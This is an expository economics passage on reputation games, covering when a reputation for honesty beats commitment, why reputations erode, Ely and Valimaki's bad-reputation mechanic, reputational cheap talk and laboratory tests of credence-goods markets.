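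A reputation for honesty may not replace commitment if customers see a more detailed record of the firm's past. In the main model, they see only the current promise and whether the firm kept each earlier one. If they can see every past promise and action, the firm may have to make the promises an honest firm would make, as well as keep its word. Fudenberg and colleagues construct an example in which, for this reason, an opportunistic firm earns only 1.75, however patient it is, although its commitment payoff is nearly 2.

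## When a reputation for honesty is worth more than full commitment

An opportunistic expert whom clients trust completely can get them to act every time. In the running example, it then earns 1 per client, twice the commitment value. This is its payoff once it knows it is free to lie. Before the expert knows whether it will be free to lie, limited credibility never raises its best expected payoff above the commitment value.

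### Free, bound and average payoffs

Suppose credibility is 2/3, the lowest level at which the expert can persuade the client, and the expert announces that it will report the state truthfully. A free expert says "high" in every state, the client acts each time, and the expert earns 1. A bound expert says "high" only when the state is high and earns 1/4. On average, the expert earns $\tfrac13\cdot1+\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac14=\tfrac12$, which equals the commitment value.

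| Credibility χ | Free expert's payoff | Bound expert's payoff | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.444 | 0.5 |
| 1 | – | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The bound expert earns $1-\tfrac{1}{2\chi}$ because it must follow a stricter rule to make up for the free expert's lies. On average, its loss cancels the free expert's gain.

In other cases the loss is larger than the gain. In Lipnowski and colleagues' example, when the central bank's credibility is 2/3, a leader who can influence the report gets a large investment every time and earns 2, which is more than the commitment value of 3/2, while a leader who can't influence it earns 1. The average is 4/3, which is less than the commitment value.

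A free expert gains only by being mistaken for a bound one. In the running example, it would earn nothing if the client could tell which expert it faced. Someone deciding whether to set up an independent institution should therefore look at the average payoff. An expert that already knows it is free will care about the free expert's payoff instead, and will prefer that clients don't find out.

A long-lived opportunistic expert is in this position from the start. Its reputation can be worth more to it than a binding rule, but only if clients never see it refuse such a rule. An honest expert loses nothing by accepting a rule that requires the truth, so if one were offered publicly, clients would take a refusal as a sign of opportunism.

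The averaging argument also implies that the opportunistic type can earn much more than the commitment value only if it starts with a good reputation. In every period, the probability that a client acts, averaged over both types of expert, is at most 1/2. If clients initially think the expert is honest with probability 0.1, the opportunistic type has weight 0.9 in this average, so it can't earn more than $0.5/0.9$, or about 0.56, however patient it is.

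### Two clients, then three

Suppose the expert advises two clients, one after the other. The honest type always tells the truth, the expert's reputation is 0.7, and the second client learns what the first state was. Payoffs in this example are sums over the two clients, and the second client's action is worth $\delta$.

The opportunistic expert says "high" to the first client whatever the state. The client's belief after "high" is

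$$\frac{0.25}{0.25+0.75\cdot0.3}=\frac{10}{19},$$

so the client acts and the expert earns 1. If the first state was high, which happens a quarter of the time, the report was true and the expert's reputation is still 0.7. It then deceives the second client too. If the state was low, the lie has exposed the expert and the second client ignores it. The expert's expected total is $1+0.25\delta$, compared with $0.5+0.5\delta$ under the best binding rule. The reputation is worth more at any level of patience.

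Lying at once is also the expert's best choice. Telling the truth in a low state would give up 1 today and gain at most one action from the second client, worth $\delta$.

A third client changes this calculation. Suppose clients expect an opportunistic expert to lie in every low state, and the first state is low. If the expert lies, it earns 1 and nothing afterwards. (The last client would ignore an exposed expert whatever it did, so the expert would have no reason to be honest with the second client, who ignores it as well.) If the expert admits that the state is low, clients conclude that it is the honest type. It can then lie to the second client and, if that client's state happens to be high, to the third as well. This is worth

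$$\delta\left(1+\tfrac14\delta\right),$$

which is more than 1 when $\delta$ is above about 0.83. A patient expert would therefore tell the truth when clients expected it to lie, so certain lying is no longer an equilibrium.

Instead, the patient expert tells the first client the truth and begins lying with the second. Its total payoff is $\tfrac14+\delta+\tfrac14\delta^2$, which is $(1-\delta)^2/4$ less than the commitment payoff. At $\delta=0.9$ the two payoffs are 1.3525 and 1.355. At $\delta=0.8$ the expert still lies immediately and earns 1.24, compared with 1.22 under commitment. Adding just one client therefore changes a reputation of 0.7 from clearly better than commitment to roughly as good, and slightly worse if the expert is patient.

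### What a nearly perfect reputation is worth

With no final client, the expert can rebuild its reputation as well as exploit it. In the long-horizon model of Mathevet and colleagues, the honest type lies in some low states, so a lie doesn't prove that the expert is opportunistic. If clients were certain that they faced the honest type, no number of lies would change their minds, and an opportunistic expert would earn 1 in every period. With no reputation, it earns at most 1/4. The expert's best payoff rises continuously between these two values as its reputation improves, so for any level of patience, that payoff exceeds the commitment value of 1/2 once the reputation is high enough.

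An expert lies in every low state only when its reputation is very high. To see why, suppose clients expect it to lie in every low state. Only the honest type would then say "low", so admitting a low state would give the expert a perfect reputation, which is worth 1 per period from the next period on, or $\delta$ today. Lying yields $1-\delta$ from the current period plus $\delta$ times the value of the remaining reputation. At $\delta=0.98$, the expert therefore prefers to lie only if the remaining reputation is worth at least about 0.98.

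At the reputation where open exploitation begins, the expert is indifferent in low states, which are worth $\delta$ to it. Its overall value $V$ then satisfies

$$V=\tfrac14\,[(1-\delta)+\delta V]+\tfrac34\,\delta,$$

which also gives about 0.98 when $\delta=0.98$. At $\delta=0.9$ it is 0.90 and at $\delta=0.8$ it is 0.81, so less patient experts start to exploit their reputations sooner.

An expert needs an extraordinary reputation to have a value of 0.98. Lying in every low state is one of the expert's best strategies until its value falls to 0.6, and an expert who does so must be able to tell about 110 lies before then. Suppose the honest type lies in a fifth of low states and the opportunistic type lies in at least a third, as the opportunistic type does in nearly all the computed cases with a patient expert. Each lie then cuts the odds that the expert is honest by at least 40 percent,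 so the odds must start above $10^{20}$ to 1 for the expert's value to stay above 0.6 through 110 lies.

Mathevet and colleagues suggest Toyota's safety recalls and Volkswagen's emissions scandal as anecdotal cases of firms relaxing their standards at the height of their popularity. Odds like these make that reading doubtful for a patient firm. It seems more likely that firms that relax their standards are impatient or don't expect anyone to catch them.

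The milder pattern, in which a better reputation makes good behaviour less likely, also appears in other models. In *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (2023), a seller can erase bad entries from its record, and customers judge it by the length of its good record. As that record grows, the seller's reputation improves, but it becomes less likely to supply high quality because each further good entry adds less to its reputation.

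### Why patience removes the advantage

For any fixed reputation short of certainty, the maximum amount by which the expert's payoff can exceed the commitment value shrinks to zero as the expert becomes more patient. This holds in every equilibrium, and Mathevet and colleagues derive it from Fudenberg and Levine's results.

The reason is that a reputation can survive only a limited number of unexpected lies. Suppose again that the honest type lies in a fifth of low states and that clients expect an opportunistic expert to lie in all of them. Each lie divides the odds that the expert is honest by five, and clients act on "high" only while those odds are at least 5 to 1. A reputation of 0.99, or odds of 99 to 1, lasts for two lies. A reputation of 0.9999, which makes clients' doubts a hundred times smaller, lasts for only five.

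The number of these lies doesn't depend on the expert's patience, but each period has weight $1-\delta$ in the average payoff, so the lies add almost nothing to it as $\delta$ approaches 1. The expert could make its reputation last longer by lying less often, but clients would then be nearly right about its behaviour, and an expert can't earn more than the commitment value when its clients are right.

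Dalkıran and Yüksel (2016), in *Stochastic Control Approach to Reputation Games*, derive the same upper bound for a wider class of games. They first consider a player who cares only about the long-run average payoff. Clients' beliefs about the player's type eventually settle, and after that the player can do no better than by committing to its best action. Dalkıran and Yüksel then extend the bound to very patient players, under an assumption that links those players' payoffs to long-run averages.

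*Trust and Betrayals* (2020) notes that the standard results for a trust game place the patient player's payoff between zero and the commitment value, but don't show that it can reach the commitment value. In the model of Mathevet and colleagues, an expert compared with an honest type that lies in a fifth of low states earns only about 0.447 in the limit. This is less than the expert would earn under commitment, so patience turns the expert's advantage over commitment into a disadvantage.

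The value of a reputation depends on whether doubt or impatience is smaller. The expert's payoff approaches 1 if patience is fixed and the reputation approaches certainty, but it ends up at or below 1/2 if the reputation is fixed and patience grows.

### Why the reputation runs out

An opportunistic expert can't keep such a reputation forever. In *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) show that if clients receive only noisy evidence of what the expert does, they eventually learn that an opportunistic expert isn't the honest type. This holds in every equilibrium, provided that clients have a single best response to the honest type's behaviour and that an opportunistic expert wouldn't behave like the honest type in a one-off encounter.

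The proof works by contradiction. Suppose clients never stopped thinking that the expert might be honest. Because they see more and more evidence, they could remain unsure only if they expected honest and opportunistic experts to behave the same way. They would then respond as if the expert were honest, and they would have seen so much evidence that one more report would hardly change their beliefs. An opportunistic expert could therefore lie with almost no harm to its reputation, and it would. But then the two types would behave differently, and clients could tell them apart.

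Noise is essential to this argument. If clients see every state and the honest type never lies, a single lie exposes the expert. The threat of exposure can keep a patient expert honest forever, and so preserve its reputation. Cripps and colleagues note that when the honest type's behaviour involves chance, even a perfect record is effectively noisy, so their result applies.

The expert's reputation can fall slowly. Suppose a very patient expert lies in a third of low states, and clients compare it with an honest type that lies in a fifth of them. A lie still multiplies the odds that the expert is honest by 0.6, and a truthful report of "low" multiplies them by 1.2, so the logarithm of the odds falls by about 0.049 per low state on average. At that rate, the expert's reputation falls from 0.5 to 0.01 over about 125 clients. If the honest type lies in 30 percent of low states, the same fall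 takes nearly 2,400 clients, because the two types are much harder to tell apart.

This result is compatible with Fudenberg and Levine's guarantee for a patient expert with a small reputation. They fix the reputation and ask how patient the expert has to be, whereas Cripps and colleagues fix the expert's patience and follow the reputation over time, until it becomes too small for the expert to benefit from it.

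Clients who arrive late may care more about how the expert behaves by then than about the expert's payoff at the start. Once an expert has lost its reputation, play approaches an equilibrium of the game without honest types. In the running example, the expert could be fully honest in that equilibrium, which gives each client 1/4, or everyone could ignore its advice. Late clients could therefore do better or worse than those who trusted the expert when its reputation was at its peak. Cripps and colleagues suggest that a model of lasting reputations needs some way to renew clients' uncertainty about the expert's type. For example, the type might change from time to time, as it could when a business changes hands.

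### Building trust and then exploiting it

Many clients never leave a review, so their evidence is often incomplete as well as noisy. Özyurt (2017), in *Deception, Exploitation and Lifespan of Buyer-Seller Relationship in Experience Goods Markets*, studies an expert, such as a handyman, who recommends a treatment to one new client after another. Each client's experience becomes public with probability $f$. The honest type of expert always tells the truth. In the running example, an expert needs a reputation of at least 2/3 to lie every time and still be believed.

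In the expert's best equilibrium, an opportunistic expert whose reputation starts below this level first builds it up. The expert admits to just enough low states to keep clients willing to act on "high", and each admission that becomes public multiplies its reputation by 3/2. An expert starting at 0.1 needs five public admissions to pass 2/3. It then says "high" to everyone until a lie becomes public, which takes $1/f$ lies on average. After that it tells the truth forever, because clients would ignore it for good if they caught it lying again.

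An expert who begins with a reputation above 2/3 can start exploiting it at once. Its average payoff is

$$w\cdot1+(1-w)\cdot\tfrac14,\qquad w=\frac{1-\delta}{(1-\delta)+\tfrac34 f\delta},$$

where $w$ is the weight on the time before exposure. With full feedback and $\delta=0.9$, this is about 0.35. An expert who has to build its reputation up from 0.1 earns about 0.30. Both are more than the 1/4 that honesty would earn, but less than the commitment value.

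Less feedback prolongs the exploitation, but Özyurt's equilibrium requires enough feedback to keep the expert honest after exposure. By lying at that stage, the expert gains $1-\delta$ but, with probability $f$, loses future payoffs worth $\delta/4$. Honesty is therefore credible only if $f$ is at least $4(1-\delta)/\delta$. With that much feedback, $w$ is at most 1/4 and the payoff is at most 7/16, so in the running example this way of building and exploiting trust never beats full commitment.

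If feedback is scarcer, clients ignore an exposed expert, whose payoff is just $w$. The table shows both cases for $\delta=0.9$ and a starting reputation of at least 2/3.

| Share of experiences that become public | After exposure | Expert's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | never exposed | 1 |
| 0.1 | clients ignore the expert | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | clients ignore the expert | 0.43 |
| 0.4 | clients ignore the expert | 0.27 |
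| 0.5 | expert is honest | 0.42 |
| 1 | expert is honest | 0.35 |

A reputation for honesty is worth more than full commitment only in the first two rows, where clients discover few or none of the expert's lies. The expert's payoff rises between 0.4 and 0.5 because clients then get enough feedback to trust the expert again after catching it in a lie.

An expert wants its clients to give feedback while it is building a reputation and to keep quiet once it has one. If the level of feedback must stay constant, an intermediate level is best for the expert. Under Özyurt's formula, that level is about 0.74 for an expert with $\delta=0.9$ that needs five public admissions.

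Özyurt finds that a client who keeps one expert for life can be no safer than one who hires a different expert for each job. A long-lived client may accept repeated deception in return for honest advice later, and the expert can keep this up indefinitely, leaving the client with an average payoff of zero. One-time clients won't accept a loss today for the sake of later clients. When both parties are equally patient, however, the expert can't get more than the commitment value this way, because the long-lived client can always stop acting and so can't have a negative average payoff. This limits the expert to 1/2 in the running example.

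### Keeping one's word or always doing the same thing

A reputation for honesty can also be worth more than commitment if the commitment is too rigid. In the main example of Fudenberg and colleagues, a firm that supplies high quality to a trusting customer gains 1 when its costs are low and loses 1 when they are high. If costs are low with probability $p$, a firm that always supplies high quality earns $2p-1$ on average, while one that customers trust to keep its word earns $p$.

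Without announcements, there are equilibria in which a patient firm with a reputation for always supplying high quality earns only $2p-1$, or 0 if that is negative. Customers see that quality was low but not that costs were high, so the firm can't make an exception without harming its reputation. A reputation for keeping its word is worth more than this by $p$ or $1-p$, whichever is smaller. The advantage is greatest when low and high costs are equally likely, and disappears when costs never change.

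Keeping one's word is also simpler than committing to a complete plan. A contractor that can't list every kind of job in advance can still tell each client who arrives what it intends to do. Fudenberg and colleagues show that such a firm is guaranteed a payoff close to $p$. If $p$ is 1/2, and the firm can supply only high quality in 1 percent of cases and only low quality in another 1 percent, a patient firm earns at least 0.46 in every equilibrium.

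This comparison is with a firm that can commit only to a single action. A firm that could commit to any plan would do much better. With $p=1/2$, it could commit to supplying high quality whenever costs are low and low quality whenever they are high, without telling customers which applies. Customers in this example buy as long as they expect high quality at least half the time, so they would always buy. The firm earns 2 when it supplies low quality to a customer who buys, so its average payoff would be 1.5. That is three times what it earns by keeping its word, because a firm that announces its quality truthfully loses every sale in which the customer would get low quality.

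## When concern for reputation hurts the expert

In most of the reputation models discussed so far, later clients learn whether a report was true even if the client who received it was too suspicious to act on it. An expert can therefore win back trust by being honest. But if suspicious clients stay away, the expert has no chance to show that it is honest. It can then lose all its business because of a small doubt, even if it wants the same thing as its clients.

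### How a well-meaning mechanic loses every customer

*Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) constructs a model in which an expert's wish to look good destroys all the gains from trade. *When is reputation bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2008) restates the model and works out how general it is. In the model, a new motorist decides each period whether to visit a mechanic. The car needs either a tune-up or a new engine, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. Later motorists see which repairs the mechanic performed but never learn whether they were necessary.

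Suppose the right repair is worth 1 to the motorist, the wrong one −2 and staying away 0. Motorists think there is a 1 percent chance that the mechanic is crooked and replaces every engine. Otherwise the mechanic is well-meaning, which here means having the same payoffs as the motorist. If motorists couldn't see past repairs, a well-meaning mechanic would always do the right repair, a visit would be worth 0.985 on average, and every motorist would come.

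Now suppose motorists can see past repairs and expect a well-meaning mechanic to do the right one every time. A crooked mechanic replaces the engine at every visit and a well-meaning one at half of them, so each replacement doubles the odds that the mechanic is crooked. A single tune-up proves that the mechanic is not crooked. Motorists come as long as they put the probability that the mechanic is crooked at 2/3 or less. Seven replacements in a row raise this probability from 1 percent to 56 percent. An eighth raises it to 72 percent, so no motorist comes again.

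Suppose a well-meaning mechanic has already replaced seven engines and the next car needs a new engine too, though eight such cars in a row are unlikely. Replacing the engine earns 1 today and nothing afterwards, which is worth $1-\delta$. A tune-up earns −2 today but restores the mechanic's reputation, for a total value of $-2(1-\delta)+\delta$. The tune-up is worth more if $\delta$ is above 3/4, so a mechanic that patient chooses it even though the car needs a new engine.

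A motorist who sees seven replacements can work this out. Whatever the car needs, a well-meaning mechanic will do a tune-up and a crooked one will replace the engine. Either way the visit is worth −1/2, so the motorist stays away. A seventh replacement therefore ends the mechanic's business just as the eighth would have, and a mechanic who has replaced six engines has the same reason to avoid another. The same argument applies to each earlier motorist, back to the first, who also stays away.

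The mechanic can't avoid this problem by replacing only some of the engines that need it. Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation in Markets*, gives a short proof. It starts from the highest level of suspicion at which motorists still come. They come only if a well-meaning mechanic does the right repair often enough in both situations, so a new engine must be clear evidence of crookedness. With the payoffs above, it multiplies the odds that the mechanic is crooked by at least 6/5. Close to the limit, motorists would therefore stop coming after one replacement, so a patient mechanic prefers the tune-up. But then motorists would not come in the first place, which contradicts the assumption that they do.

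The short proof assumes that motorists always return to a mechanic they know to be well-meaning. Without this assumption, motorists visit occasionally in some equilibria, but the well-meaning mechanic's average payoff still approaches zero as the mechanic becomes more patient. If a tune-up brought back a lot of business, the mechanic would do unnecessary tune-ups to get it, and the unravelling would start again.

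Fudenberg and Levine's guarantee for patient experts doesn't rescue the mechanic, because motorists who stay away see nothing that could correct their expectations.

### When the market collapses and what prevents it

Ely and colleagues show that the same thing happens whenever a few conditions all hold. Clients can refuse to deal with the expert but can't punish it more harshly than that. They deal with the expert only if good conduct is likely enough. Good conduct sometimes produces evidence that looks bad, as when a car really needs a new engine. The expert can make this evidence less likely, and all other evidence more likely, by behaving in a way that clients don't want.

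A teacher who gives no advice can face the same problem. In one of their examples, good teaching earns a good evaluation 90 percent of the time, while manipulating the evaluations always earns one. A good evaluation in a single term isn't worth manipulating for, so the teacher would normally teach well. But a teacher who cares about future terms, and whom students might mistake for a bad one, is tempted to manipulate. A teacher who manipulates has no reason to teach well, so students don't take the class.

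The mechanic's temptation matters only if it keeps motorists away, which depends on how often cars need new engines. Suppose the probability is 1/4, the same as the prior in the running example. A mechanic who only does tune-ups is right three times out of four, and a visit is worth $\tfrac34-\tfrac14\cdot2=\tfrac14$. Motorists therefore come even if they expect only tune-ups, so a well-meaning mechanic can prove its good intentions with one tune-up and be honest from then on. At this prior, the market collapses only if a wrong repair harms the motorist more than three times as much as the right one helps.

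With the original odds, a well-meaning mechanic also benefits if motorists think the mechanic may be an honest type committed to the right repair. If the probability of this type is above 1/3, motorists come whatever a well-meaning mechanic would do, and a patient one can earn almost 1. Smaller probabilities may not help. When the chance of a crooked mechanic is 1 percent, the condition that Ely and colleagues derive implies that a patient mechanic still earns almost nothing if the probability of the honest type is at most about 0.6 percent. When the chance of a crooked mechanic is one in a million, the honest type can be nearly eight times as likely as the crooked one and still not help. A well-meaning mechanic wants to distinguish itself from a crooked one whether or not a committed type exists.

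A mechanic who can pay motorists to come can escape the trap. If the payment is slightly more than 1/2 per visit, motorists gain even from a useless repair, while a smaller payment changes nothing. A well-meaning mechanic can show they aren't crooked by paying once, because a crooked mechanic never pays.

In theory, better information about past repairs helps less than one might expect. Suppose motorists also learn whether each repaired car ran properly, but the mechanic's diagnosis is wrong 1 percent of the time. Ely and colleagues prove that a sufficiently patient mechanic still earns almost nothing, however small the error rate. But the patience this requires can be extreme. If one more failed engine replacement would drive motorists away, but a successful one would not, the mechanic would be giving up 3 today to avoid a 1 percent risk of losing them. That is worthwhile only if $\delta$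 is above about 0.997, instead of 3/4. Ely and colleagues acknowledge that their bound does not apply to a mechanic with a given level of patience once errors become rare enough, so accurate reviews may well protect most real mechanics.

Hiding older repairs from motorists is less promising. According to *Bad Reputation Under Bounded And Fading Memory*, the market still fails if motorists see a long stretch of recent history, because when some stay away, those who come after them have a reason to stay away too. If motorists see only a short stretch, the market survives because the record contains too little information to change their decisions.

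Ely and Välimäki find that the loss is avoidable when clients also have long-run objectives. A motorist who will need a mechanic for years can risk a bad visit to learn something useful. But long relationships don't fully solve the problem. In *Bad Reputation in Relational Contracting*, Deb, Pai and Mitchell study a principal who decides how long to keep trying an expert who may be unable to produce anything of value. Every expert wants to be kept on as long as possible, and reputational incentives can become so strong that only very inefficient behaviour keeps them in check.

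### Looking unbiased

An adviser who only gives advice may also lie to avoid looking biased. In Morris's 2001 paper on political correctness, which Wolitzky summarises, an adviser either shares the client's interests or always wants the client to take the same action. The adviser and client meet twice, and both kinds of adviser care much more about the second decision. In the only equilibrium, both kinds give the same advice at the first meeting, whatever they know.

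In the running example, suppose a biased adviser always wants the client to act, and the client initially thinks the adviser is unbiased with probability 0.8. The client makes the second decision without learning whether the first report was true. If an unbiased adviser told the truth and a biased one always said "high", the client would act on "high". But after hearing it, the client would think the adviser unbiased with probability only 0.5, which is too low for a second "high" to be convincing. A report of "low" would prove that the adviser is unbiased.

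In a high state, an unbiased adviser therefore gains 1 today if it tells the truth. If it lies, the client will listen to it next time, which is worth 1/4 on average. If the second decision matters more than four times as much as the first, the unbiased adviser says "low". A biased adviser has an even stronger reason to say this, because it can use the client's trust in every state. Since everyone says "low", the first report tells the client nothing, and no adviser's reputation improves.

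### Looking well informed

Many experts worry more about seeming incompetent than about seeming biased. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) studies an expert who has no stake in the client's decision and wants only to look well informed. The expert sees a signal about the state, and abler experts see more accurate signals. An evaluator later compares the report with the true state. In general, the expert does not report honestly, even with no stake in the decision.

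In their simplest case there are two states, two possible signals and an expert who doesn't know its own ability. Being right improves its reputation and being wrong damages it, so the expert reports whichever state is more likely. With a prior of 1/4, a "high" signal that is right 70 percent of the time raises the probability of the high state only to

$$\frac{0.25\cdot0.7}{0.25\cdot0.7+0.75\cdot0.3}=\frac{7}{16}.$$

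The low state is still more likely, so the expert says "low" despite the signal. Honest reporting is an equilibrium at this prior only if signals are right at least 75 percent of the time on average. The client in the running example loses nothing from the misreport, because it wouldn't act at a belief of 7/16 anyway, but a client willing to act at a belief of 0.4 would lose valuable advice. These experts are least willing to report surprising news, which such a client may need.

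Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that when signals can take a continuous range of values, full honesty is impossible except in special cases. The expert can convey only part of what it knows, as in Crawford and Sobel's model, although here the expert and the client don't disagree about what the client should do. In the main examples, the expert shades its report towards what everyone already expected, because an extreme forecast looks as if it came from a poor signal.

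Experts who know their own ability may exaggerate instead. More able experts hold more extreme beliefs, so if the evaluator takes the report to be the expert's honest best forecast, the expert exaggerates to look more able. Competition doesn't solve the problem. If experts' signals are independent given the state, each expert has the same incentives as it would alone, even if it cares about its reputation relative to the others.

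### Publishing a panel's conflicts of interest

Members of a drug-approval panel may want to look competent and also have ties to the drug's maker. Lukyanov and Salakhov (2026), in *Anonymous Accountability*, ask how much the public should learn about such ties. Each member files a named report on a yes-or-no question, and has a conflict of interest that makes them personally worse off for giving one of the two answers. The truth eventually comes out and affects each member's reputation for ability.

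An auditor knows every member's conflicts. It can keep them secret, publish them by name, or publish only how many members have a conflict in each direction. It publishes nothing until the reports are final. The table shows how much a member's reputation gains, on average, from following evidence that goes against its conflict when few members do so, with the gain under secrecy set to 1.

| Panel size | Conflicts secret | Conflicts published by name | Only the count published |
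|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.20 |
| Very large | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

Publishing conflicts of interest by name weakens the incentive to be honest because it gives members an excuse. If a member with ties to the drug's maker wrongly calls the drug safe, the public blames the ties and learns little about the member's ability. When only the number of members with ties is public, no individual member has this excuse. Publishing the number also makes honesty easier to notice. If six of ten members have ties that favour "safe" but only five say "safe", at least one must have spoken against their own interest. With ten or more members, publishing the number gives a stronger incentive to be honest than secrecy does.

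Lukyanov and Salakhov prove that, for given reporting behaviour, named reports reveal as much about the true answer when published with a count of conflicts as with a full list of them. For some strengths of reputational concern, members follow their conflicts and ignore contrary evidence under both secrecy and full disclosure, while publishing the count also allows an equilibrium in which some follow the evidence. This equilibrium requires a large panel, and the uninformative one remains possible. The method fails if outsiders can already guess each member's conflict from public affiliations.

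### Records that sellers can erase

A public record can also lose its value because the expert controls it. In *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records*, a seller can erase bad reviews at low cost, and customers don't see how long the seller has been in business. If sellers typically stay in business long enough, an opportunistic seller earns close to its worst possible payoff in every equilibrium, even if most sellers are honest and never erase anything.

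An opportunistic seller can keep its current record by cheating and erasing, so it supplies high quality only if another good review raises its future payoff by enough to cover the extra cost. Because that payoff has a ceiling, the seller must be able to reach the ceiling within a limited number of reviews. But honest sellers who stay in business long enough have long records, so a short record looks suspicious and each new review reassures customers only slightly. The seller can reach the ceiling quickly enough despite this slow progress only if opportunistic sellers sometimes give up on building a record, which they are willing to do only if building one is worth almost nothing.

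When honest sellers are common enough for customers to trust a stranger, an opportunistic seller would be much better off if no seller had a record. The same is true of Ely and Välimäki's mechanic, although the motorists in that model stop learning, while customers here learn too slowly.

### Checking honesty by refusing advice

Clients who can't tell after a treatment whether it was necessary can still check an expert by refusing treatment and seeing what the untreated problem does. Fong and colleagues study a market in which only the more serious problem is worth fixing and a one-time expert would sell nothing. Repeated dealings make trade possible because clients monitor the expert by sometimes rejecting its recommendations.

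The expert's profit never falls as the expert becomes more patient, but it never reaches the level that full efficiency would allow. Refusals are informative only if some clients turn down treatment they may need, so monitoring wastes part of the surplus. In the expert's most profitable equilibrium, a very patient expert leaves some problems untreated that are worth fixing, and a moderately patient one treats some that aren't. By contrast, a patient seller can reach full efficiency if clients can judge the quality of a good after buying it.

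### Do people harm clients to look honest?

Laboratory experiments on credence goods, including one by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), have mostly examined overtreatment and overcharging. *Doing Bad to Look Good* (Soraperra, Suvorov and colleagues, 2019) tests directly for the mechanic's mistake. In the experiment, 176 students in Amsterdam played buyers and sellers of repairs. The buyer needed a minor repair five times out of six and a major one otherwise, and only the seller knew which. The seller earned 6 points from a minor repair and 7 from a major one, while the buyer earned 10 from the right repair and 5 from the wrong one.

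| What the buyer could see or do | Sellers choosing a minor repair when the buyer needed it | Sellers choosing a minor repair when the buyer needed a major one |
|---|---|---|
| Seller anonymous | 37% | 5% |
| Buyer saw who the seller was | 49% | 4% |
| Buyer also rated the seller, and the experimenters announced sellers' choices | 70% | 10% |
| Buyer saw who the seller was and could share 15 extra points with them | 83% | 34% |

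When buyers could reward them, sellers withheld a third of the major repairs that buyers needed, even though this immediately left both sides worse off. Buyers gave sellers about two points less after a major repair, which gave sellers a reason to withhold it. Sellers who had chosen the right repair for an anonymous buyer still made this harmful choice about a quarter of the time. Embarrassment alone did little to make sellers withhold needed repairs.

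Buyers still gained from the sellers' concern for reputation. When the two cases are weighted by how often they occurred, sellers chose the right repair about 80 percent of the time if buyers could reward them, and 47 percent if sellers were anonymous. Most of these sellers would otherwise have overcharged, whereas Ely and Välimäki's mechanic is well-meaning and has no greed that a concern for reputation could restrain. The buyers also had to accept whatever repair they got, so the experiment tests the mechanic's temptation but not whether the market would collapse.

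In *Is reputation good or bad?*, Grosskopf and Sarin come closer to testing the collapse. In their experiment, a long-lived player meets a series of short-lived ones, who in some versions can see the long-lived player's past choices. Reputation was seldom harmful, and where it could help, it helped less than theory predicts. When protecting a reputation meant hurting the other player, concern for that player usually outweighed concern for reputation. The well-meaning mechanic in the theory also cares about the motorist, but will let one motorist's engine suffer to protect future business. The people in this experiment were less willing to do that kind of harm.
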